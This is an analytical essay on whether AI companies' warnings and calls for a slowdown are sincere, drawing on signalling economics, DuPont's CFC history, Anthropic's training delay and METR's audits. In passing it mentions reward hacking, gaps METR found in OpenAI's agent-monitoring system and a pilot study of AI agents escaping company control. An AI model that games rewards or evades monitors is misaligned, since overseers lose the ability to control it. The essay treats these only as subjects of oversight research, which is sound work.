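Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how an action can reveal information that talk cannot. In his example, an employer cannot see whether an applicant's work is worth 1 or 2 but can see how much education they have. Education does not make anyone more productive, but a unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones half as much.

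Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets the education is left with $2-1.5=0.5$, which is less than the wage of 1 without it. A more productive applicant is left with $2-0.75=1.25$, which is more. Only the more productive applicants get the education, so the employer's belief about what it means is correct. If the employer required only half a unit, both groups would get it, and the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

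A credible signal must cost enough, and it must cost those who would fake it more than those who would not. A billion dollars of advertising about safety would fail this test, because a careless company could buy the same advertisements for the same price. A delayed release does better. Careless and careful companies both lose revenue, but a company that fears an accident gets something it values in return.

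Embedded evaluators should also pass, at least in theory. An honest company that admits them gives up some privacy, while one that hides incidents risks exposure. Evaluators also change the kind of communication. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If outsiders can check a company's records, the public can at least treat a refusal to show them as suspicious.

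Karpf doubts it would work this way. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose enormous fines, whereas Anthropic would be inviting its evaluators in. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he thinks evaluators who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. If they earn the same, he thinks the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed.

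If Karpf is right, even a company with something to hide has little to fear from embedded evaluators, so outsiders learn little about a company from its decision to admit them. He cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, that it is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Outsiders could test these charges by asking who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they can publish without permission. Amodei has partly answered Karpf by asking governments to require companies to admit such evaluators.

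Reputation can give speakers a reason to be honest even without costly signals. Spence deliberately studied job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies address the same audiences every few months, and if one raises false alarms for profit, people may ignore its next warning. Reputation works slowly as a check on predictions about events that may be years away, and better on claims that outsiders can verify within months.

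### When rules help the company that asks for them

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A company can gain from a rule that makes its own business more expensive, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large producer's cost per unit and $3 to everyone else's, and the market price rises by $2. The large producer earns $1 more per unit. Compliance costs often work like this, because a company with billions in revenue can easily afford a safety team that costs $10 million a year, while the same expense would ruin a start-up.

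The same year, Bruce Yandle, another economist, pointed out that such companies often have allies with better motives. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers liked the bans because they could sell more when legal shops were closed. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public while pleasing the bootleggers. In debates about AI, critics cast safety researchers as the Baptists and the companies as the bootleggers, although a company can plausibly be both.

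The chemical company DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces its conduct over almost two decades. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont responded by helping to pay for research, promising to stop production if credible evidence showed a serious threat, and lobbying against restrictions. It warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people.

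Restrictions on aerosols came anyway and left American producers with too many factories and poor profits. DuPont had found possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they cost more, and customers would not switch while they could still buy CFCs. When estimates of the damage fell in the early 1980s and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, DuPont stopped funding its research into alternatives.

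In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would seriously deplete ozone, and the company came out in favour of international limits. By then it also had a commercial reason, because it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, but only if governments created the market by restricting CFCs. The substitutes were hard to make, so a few large producers would gain and small ones, especially in developing countries, would lose. According to Dialogue Earth, the head of DuPont's Freon division spoke in 1988 of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market", and the company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

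*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) places the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents in the 1940s. That is too early to fit some people's claim that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were about to expire. Critics of AI companies should check such details as carefully as they would check the companies' claims, because a motive can sound convincing and still be wrong.

DuPont remained cautious even after 1986. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis", as the campaign group Greenpeace recounts in *Du Pont*. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while American regulators wanted 10. In March 1988 an international panel reported unexpectedly large ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

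The hazard was real. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the Montreal Protocol has since halted 99% of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals. It would have been wrong to dismiss the danger in 1986 because DuPont stood to profit, or to accept the company's assurances in 1975. The best evidence came from aircraft measurements and the 1988 panel, whose only industry member was a DuPont scientist.

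The comparison with AI is imperfect. DuPont played down the danger until it had something else to sell, whereas Anthropic warned about AI while AI was its entire business. AI also has no obvious substitute that companies could sell if development slowed, though a leading developer might profit if limits on progress made it harder for others to catch up. The largest difference is that scientists could measure ozone without relying on DuPont, while much of what is known about frontier models comes from the companies that build them.

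### Where Alexander and Karpf disagree

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the three cynical explanations "clearly false". He argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, including many academics and several people who gave up valuable shares to leave, and that the leaders who now issue warnings were worried before they had companies to promote. He also argues that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

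The expert evidence is most useful for judging the danger. If people with nothing to sell reach the same conclusion as Anthropic, readers can give weight to their judgement and worry less about what Anthropic gains. But the expert evidence doesn't show why a company chose to publicise its concern in a particular week.

The leaders' early statements are good evidence that they did not invent the danger to sell a product. They are weaker evidence about why the leaders stress it now, since someone can hold a belief for ten years and start repeating it more loudly once it becomes useful. Scaring the public to get mild rules would also be a foolish strategy, because the company may well end up with severe ones. That is a reason to doubt that companies are doing it, but companies do sometimes make bad bets, and Anthropic's investors did not seem to mind its warnings.

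Dave Karpf often dissects technology executives' manifestos, but like Alexander, he rejects the hype explanation. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks the insiders who warn of catastrophe believe what they say, and that hype is a by-product of their warnings. He objects to what others conclude from that sincerity, and a week later he argued that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic".

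| Question | Alexander | Karpf |
|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker sincere? | Yes | Amodei is, but Altman and Musk are not |
| Is the claim true? | Independent experts' concern supports it | Insiders' belief is no reason for others to believe it |
| Should the speaker design the remedy? | Denies that a wish to capture regulation explains the warnings | No, even if the speaker means well |

They agree about Amodei's sincerity and disagree mostly about whether the claim is true. Karpf argues that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking that he considers close to a cult. He argues that its members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. If he is right, a hundred worried insiders provide little more evidence than one, because their views, like three companies' warnings, are not independent.

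But this argument works poorly against Alexander's wider group of experts. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, and they are unlikely to have all absorbed the idea from one online community. Karpf's account of how the belief spread also cannot show that it is false. The Hugging Face break-in happened regardless of anyone's philosophy. Karpf is more convincing when he says that the insiders' sincerity alone should not persuade anyone.

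Alexander and Karpf mostly address different questions about the remedy. Alexander rebuts the idea that companies issue warnings to capture regulation. Karpf worries that they will capture it anyway, because well-meaning executives tend to favour the rules they already follow. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. A sincere company would ask for this because it thinks the practices work, and a cynical one because its rivals would have to catch up, so the request alone is not enough to tell whether a company is sincere.

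However, Karpf's claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic is too strong. According to a Lawfare essay on his views, Amodei has repeatedly insisted that rules should burden smaller companies less if they are not at the frontier. That position is hard to explain as an attempt to crush start-ups, though such rules might still burden companies close to catching up. Amodei's November requests on state laws and liability, which came after Karpf wrote, also fit the claim poorly. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with both requests.

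Amodei has asked Congress for a law, so Karpf's September accusation that he wants the industry simply to regulate itself does not describe his position now. Karpf's narrower objection, that a regulated company should not decide the shape of that law, still applies. Good motives can also have bad effects. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands, which could happen even if no executive intended it.

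Karpf struggles to say who would be better placed to write the rules. He favours stronger government action in principle, but he expects no sensible AI policy from the Trump administration. He would rather slow the industry by opposing new data centres and wait for a financial crash to weaken the companies. Waiting could take too long if the danger is as close as Amodei believes, but Karpf does not think it is that close.

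The later history of CFCs suggests how to accept a company's support without accepting all its terms. Maxwell and Briscoe describe how Congress in 1990 taxed the windfall profits that producers would otherwise have made from scarce CFCs. Over DuPont's objections, Congress also limited many of the substitutes the company had hoped to sell, because they damaged the ozone layer too. Congress could treat Amodei's five principles the same way, for instance by requiring embedded evaluators but letting a public agency choose and pay them.

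## What the companies' earlier statements and later conduct show

If AI leaders believe their own warnings, they should have been worried before they had anything to sell and should be willing to lose something now. Anthropic is the easiest company to test on both points because there are records of Amodei's views from long before he co-founded it, and outside evaluators have since examined some of its internal data.

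### Before there was a company to promote

On October 27, 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined a recorded discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had been warning about superintelligence for years. MIRI later released a 62-page transcript (MIRI, 2014). Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, opened the discussion by saying that he, Amodei and the graduate student Jacob Steinhardt often complained to one another about the institute's strategy.

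The conversation supports parts of both Alexander's and Karpf's accounts. As Alexander says, Amodei was discussing the danger years before Anthropic existed. But he was discussing it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Rationalist movement, which Karpf blames for spreading the belief. Amodei seems to have taken part more as a critic than as a follower. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so the wording may not be exactly his.

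Amodei wrote in his November essay that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, soon recognised the risks, and was working on them by 2016. That year he and five other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covered problems such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The paper deliberately focused on practical accidents, so it is better evidence that he was interested in safety than that he feared human extinction.

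Amodei was at OpenAI by July 2017. The blog post *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) described him as concerned about AI risk and reported his view that the most valuable safety research also helps solve present-day problems. Fortune later made much the same point as a criticism, arguing that Anthropic's safety work had made its models easier to sell.

Amodei's proposed remedy is old too. Alexander quotes a podcast from the same month, in which Amodei said he hoped that AI organisations would cooperate as more of them entered the field. That year Amodei also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. This account relies on Hedley's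 memory of an old meeting, but the plan closely resembles the one Amodei published in September 2026. Amodei evidently did not invent the danger, or the idea of coordinating against it, to help Anthropic sell shares. He may still exaggerate the danger or choose a convenient moment to talk about it.

Musk and Altman also warned early. In August 2014, more than a year before he co-founded OpenAI, Musk wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, though he had already invested in DeepMind. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he told Musk, in an email later made public through a lawsuit, that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that it would be good for someone other than Google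 to do it first. OpenAI launched that December. Altman saw the danger partly as a reason to build AI, so his early warning did not reliably show whether he would later slow down.

There is less early evidence about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His best-known early public act on the subject was signing an open letter on beneficial AI in 2015, but he had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and already had a company to promote. The evidence is clearer for another founder, Shane Legg, who discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before the company was founded.

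Zuckerberg has consistently taken the opposite view. In 2017 he called doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible", and in 2026 he rejected a coordinated slowdown. Neither his consistency nor Amodei's is evidence of whether AI is safe or dangerous.

### What people and companies gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage it. Alexander writes that the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down that May after press reports about the agreements, so Kokotajlo seems to have risked the money without losing it. He did not know OpenAI would back down when he refused, so his refusal is as good evidence of his sincerity as if he had lost the money.

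Alexander gives no exact sum for Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic two months before its shares began trading, but thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. Coxon had joined only that year, so he may have left before much of it vested. Alexander also says that dozens of other people left AI companies to warn about the danger or campaign against it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who quit Google in 2023. Alexander rather oddly describes Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company.

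These departures lend more credibility to the warnings than to the companies. Coxon accused his employer, Anthropic, of gambling with people's lives, so the company can hardly take credit for what he gave up by leaving.

Companies say they have made sacrifices. In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". In November he added that it had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside.

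Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons is among the easier cases to check, because a customer was on the other side of the dispute. In most other cases, outsiders would need to know what the company would have earned if it had chosen differently. The refusal shows that Anthropic will disappoint an important customer on principle. However, the dispute was about how someone else would use its models, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would make them less capable or build them more slowly.

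AP reported in September that OpenAI had held off its own stock offering for the year while it worked on safety. That may have been a comparable sacrifice, but companies postpone offerings for many reasons, and they can sell the shares later.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic made a more relevant sacrifice when it postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on November 30. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety projects. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the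 delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's models are now improving at twice their earlier rate, six weeks of progress equals about 12 weeks at the old pace. The loss is probably smaller, since the delay affects one stage of training for one model, and Anthropic can keep selling and improving its current models in the meantime. Outsiders also can't easily tell when training would otherwise have begun, and a six-week delay caused by a late shipment of chips would have looked much the same to them.

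Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before the announcement. They rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices can jump for many reasons, and a sincere decision can be popular with investors, but the rise makes it harder to present the delay as a financial sacrifice.

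Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has accepted on its own less than a quarter of the shortest wait it would impose on the industry. One reasonable argument for the difference is that a wait hurts a company more when its rivals don't have to wait too.

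Anthropic also kept releasing models. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of the evaluator's work, includes a summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 from September 22, ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Lotz notes that Amodei counts paused launches among Anthropic's voluntary steps, and Amodei had said in September that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic must also have trained most or all of Opus 5.5 before the essay. For these reasons, release dates are a poor test of pacing. The models' rate of improvement is a more useful test, and METR spent the autumn trying to measure it.

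### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began a month before Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, so the promise did not prompt it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access to internal data as "unprecedented". Anthropic supplied training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

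Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The public part of their case relies heavily on an index that combines scores from many tests. In METR's main analysis, the index was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October.

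In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if researchers work 12 times faster, the company's models need not improve 12 times faster, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up can still take days to run. Employees' impressions of progress, even sincere ones, are therefore a poor substitute for measurement.

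METR's findings support Amodei's claim in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Insiders had arguably been closer to the truth than some careful outsiders. Mowshowitz points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. But the findings also show no sign that Anthropic had slowed down by October. Amodei had called for a slower pace while his own company was moving about as fast as it ever had. He had not broken a promise, since he had never committed the company to a particular rate.

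#### The August risk report

Anthropic had given a lower figure in August. In the public version of its risk report, which covered events up to July 15, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

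In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

Describing 1.97 as "not yet" a doubling fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic exaggerates its models' power, because a company that wanted to impress investors with self-improving AI would have rounded up. But Anthropic also had a reason to stay below two, since a doubling is a threshold in its safety policy. "Not yet" may also have been a fair description of what the company believed, because the private report said that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

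METR had criticized this part of Anthropic's reporting once before, in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse to show much. METR also said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate the work. By October, METR believed that something like this was happening.

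#### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is seriously limited because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Even so, it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

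Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. A British House of Commons committee then asked for an explanation. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR but could not give the committee the redacted material. White called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

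The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help anyone judge Anthropic's motives, because a company would hide its best methods from competitors whether it feared a faster race or wanted to win the race. A public agency could read the evidence in confidence and say whether METR had interpreted it fairly.

Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it removed nothing. However, the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic cut heavily from the later review, for which METR had seen much more.

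Jurkovic and colleagues started their work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, so they did not have the access it promised. They expected better terms in future. Amodei has since written that embedded evaluators are at work, but the METR reviews published by early November do not show what those evaluators can see or say.

METR's finances partly address Karpf's worry about who would pay such people. The nonprofit relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). AI companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August METR reported that it had secured around $71 million in commitments in six months, which should also help with the complaint that it has too few staff. It still can't study a company that refuses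 it access.

Anthropic also has an internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### Safety policies and promises to pause

Anthropic's current safety policy, in force since July 2026, defines the threshold that METR had in mind. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

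1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought it already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not accept that current models were enough to meet it.

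The word "expects" gives Anthropic a lot of discretion. It should make the warning come earlier, because the company doesn't have to wait until the acceleration has happened. But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations, and Anthropic moved from "not yet" to "met" in three months, while METR was examining its data.

Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise that depends partly on its position relative to competitors. It gave the same reasoning then as in the June post, so its view has been fairly consistent this year. But it gave up a rule that might have forced it to stop, and later chose a six-week delay whose terms it could set itself.

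OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from earlier commitments. All four companies, and xAI, had published safety policies by February 2025, according to METR's list. When four competitors loosen their promises, competition is a more likely cause than any one leader's bad faith. But none of these promises is good evidence of what a company will do when keeping its word would hurt its business.

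### Lobbying

AI companies took different positions on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and made them liable for certain catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

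OpenAI's opposition to the bill is hard to reconcile with Altman's general support for regulation, though the company argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Musk's support is harder to explain as self-interest, since the bill would have covered xAI, but a newcomer might have welcomed rules that slowed down the leading companies.

In 2025, Amodei publicly lobbied against an attempt to block state AI regulation without replacing it with a federal law. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now supports three bills aimed at slowing or restraining China's AI development. The bills fit his argument that democracies can risk slowing down only if China cannot catch up, but they would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors.

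Lobbying disclosures will add little for some time. American companies report federal lobbying every quarter, and the reports for October to December are not due until January 2027. The reports list spending and subjects but need not include the company's position, so if Anthropic or OpenAI lobbied on a pacing bill, its report might not show whether it wanted the bill stronger or weaker.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

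OpenAI's statements changed considerably in 2026. In June, it argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By September, Pachocki was saying that OpenAI would hold back on its own if needed. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want governments to decide and still stop when they haven't, but only the second could require OpenAI to give anything up.

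OpenAI has also let outsiders look for faults. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, found several gaps. OpenAI said the same month that it now monitored its most capable models during every run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards. This is a better sign than a general statement of concern, because the company let outsiders find a weakness and then described a specific change. Anthropic deserves similar credit for allowing a METR test in March that found new vulnerabilities in its monitoring.

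METR lists no comparable study of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI alone, so there is less evidence about them. The best available comparison is METR's February and March 2026 pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might escape its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| Company | California's SB 1047 in 2024 | METR's pilot in early 2026 | A coordinated slowdown in September 2026 |
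|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after changes | Took part | Proposed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Took part | In favour if others join |
| Google DeepMind | Google opposed | Google took part | Endorsed the general direction |
| Meta | Opposed | Took part | Rejected it |
| xAI | Musk in favour | Not named as a participant | Musk in favour |

The companies' support for a slowdown does not match their willingness to accept scrutiny. Zuckerberg rejected a slowdown, but Meta had let METR study its agents. Musk said Amodei was right, but xAI is the only one of the five companies that did not take part in METR's pilot. METR may not have invited xAI, and the pilot took place six months before Musk's endorsement, so xAI's absence doesn't prove hypocrisy. But the first step of the plan Musk endorsed is to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and xAI can do that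 on its own.

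## How researchers, rival companies and officials responded

In a short interview with Scientific American in June, Noah Giansiracusa rejected Anthropic's post. He saw no cause for concern about self-improving AI, and he did not think Anthropic wanted to slow down or that anyone could make the industry do so. Other critics objected to AI companies helping to write their own rules. People often treated these objections as one, although each requires different evidence.

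### Scientists on the danger

Giansiracusa thought that the large share of Anthropic's code written by Claude showed that the technology was helpful, rather than "a great leap". Gary Marcus, an AI specialist, called the post a "bait and switch", according to Fudan University. He argued that Anthropic's evidence was about programming tools that people supervise, while its warning was about AI that improves itself without people. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argued that physical constraints limit self-improvement and that today's language models understand too little about the physical world.

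Marcus's distinction is sound, and Favaro and Clark had also made it when they wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived. But newer evidence on speed has weakened the sceptics' case. Giansiracusa said in June that progress might or might not speed up. By October, METR thought that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, pointed out that humanity still existed three years after the 2023 pause letter and that American unemployment was only 4.3%. The unemployment figure counts against predictions of rapid job losses, but neither fact is much evidence about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

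Some of the most distinguished scientists in the field, who are not selling a frontier model, are about as worried as the companies. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, according to Alexander. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, said in 2023 that there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's estimate alongside Amodei's of a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation.

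LeCun, the least worried of the three prizewinners, runs an AI company that Alexander says is worth $3 billion. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because he has a company to promote should be equally suspicious of LeCun, but it would be better to examine both men's arguments.

A few famous scientists may not represent their field, so surveys of ordinary researchers are useful. Katja Grace has led the largest series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to her *FAQ* for AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round. They collected answers that October from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and checked whether some groups were more likely to take part than others.

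*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers to a question about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, and a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. The typical researcher was therefore less worried than Amodei but far from certain that he was wrong.

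Alexander reports higher figures for the 2024 round. Over half of the 1,580 respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 72% wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority. Researchers may have become more worried in a year, but Grace's team had asked about extinction in several ways in 2023, so different wording could also explain part of the rise.

These researchers know a great deal about AI, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so their answers are more useful as a check on the companies' warnings than as forecasts. They answered before any of the 2026 calls, so they cannot have been reacting to Anthropic's stock offering. They may have been reacting to earlier company statements, since the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement five months before the 2023 survey.

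Neither round settles whether researchers want a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines people who would accept Amodei's plan with people who would go much further. Amodei has called a stop undesirable.

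### Doubts about sincerity

Giansiracusa based his doubts about sincerity on Amodei's essays and concluded that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". That was a reasonable reading in June, when Amodei was asking for tests before release but no limit on training. It fits Amodei's September essay less well.

Mark Riedl accused all the big AI companies of joining the "hype train" about recursive self-improvement, rather than criticizing the proposed pause. His complaint is therefore partly about whether the danger is as close as the companies claim. If they were exaggerating, a slowdown would be unnecessary even if they sincerely wanted one.

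Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, was more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, he took the warning seriously because AI might outrun people's ability to understand and redirect it, even if no AI system ever resisted correction. But he thought the stock offering deserved scrutiny, as did a Financial Times report, published within a day of the post, that Anthropic had placed engineers at the National Security Agency to help the agency use the Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. Hahn considered neither "necessarily disqualifying". He concluded that governments should be wary of any framework built around the preferences of leading AI companies, which is sensible whether or not Anthropic meant what it said.

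Anthropic had promised to consult policymakers, researchers and civil society. The Internet Governance Project wrote that if Anthropic sincerely wanted all relevant views, it would invite the project to take part.

### Whether a slowdown could work

Hahn mainly objected that Anthropic had described a pause without explaining how it would end. In its June post, Anthropic acknowledged that an agreement must specify what would lift the pause, but it did not propose any conditions. Hahn wanted to know what alignment research would have to achieve, how well people would need to understand how models work internally, and who would verify this. He argued that without such criteria, a pause only defers the problem. OpenAI's proposed safety bars could serve as criteria, but OpenAI left governments to decide how high to set them.

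He also objected to the comparison with nuclear arms control, because those treaties restricted weapons, not physics research, while an AI pause would restrict research itself. He thought neither the United States nor China had enough reason to comply with a pause, which he called "structurally unlikely".

The Internet Governance Project thought that getting countries to agree to a pause would be harder than detecting violations. Even if inspectors reliably caught a powerful country cheating, nobody could force it to stop. The group had once promoted a neutral international body to identify the perpetrators of cyberattacks, and had learned that states would not commit to an institution just because they saw the need for it. It also feared that enforcing a pause would require surveillance of computing around the world. However, the group assumed that every government and every computer firm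 would have to take part in a moratorium, while Anthropic had asked only for well-resourced developers at or near the frontier to do so.

In September, *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, cited an expert who thought a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. Giansiracusa had given a simpler reason in June why a slowdown would be difficult, which was that Musk "would never slow down". Musk has since endorsed a slowdown but has not yet shown that he would carry one out.

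#### The antitrust problem

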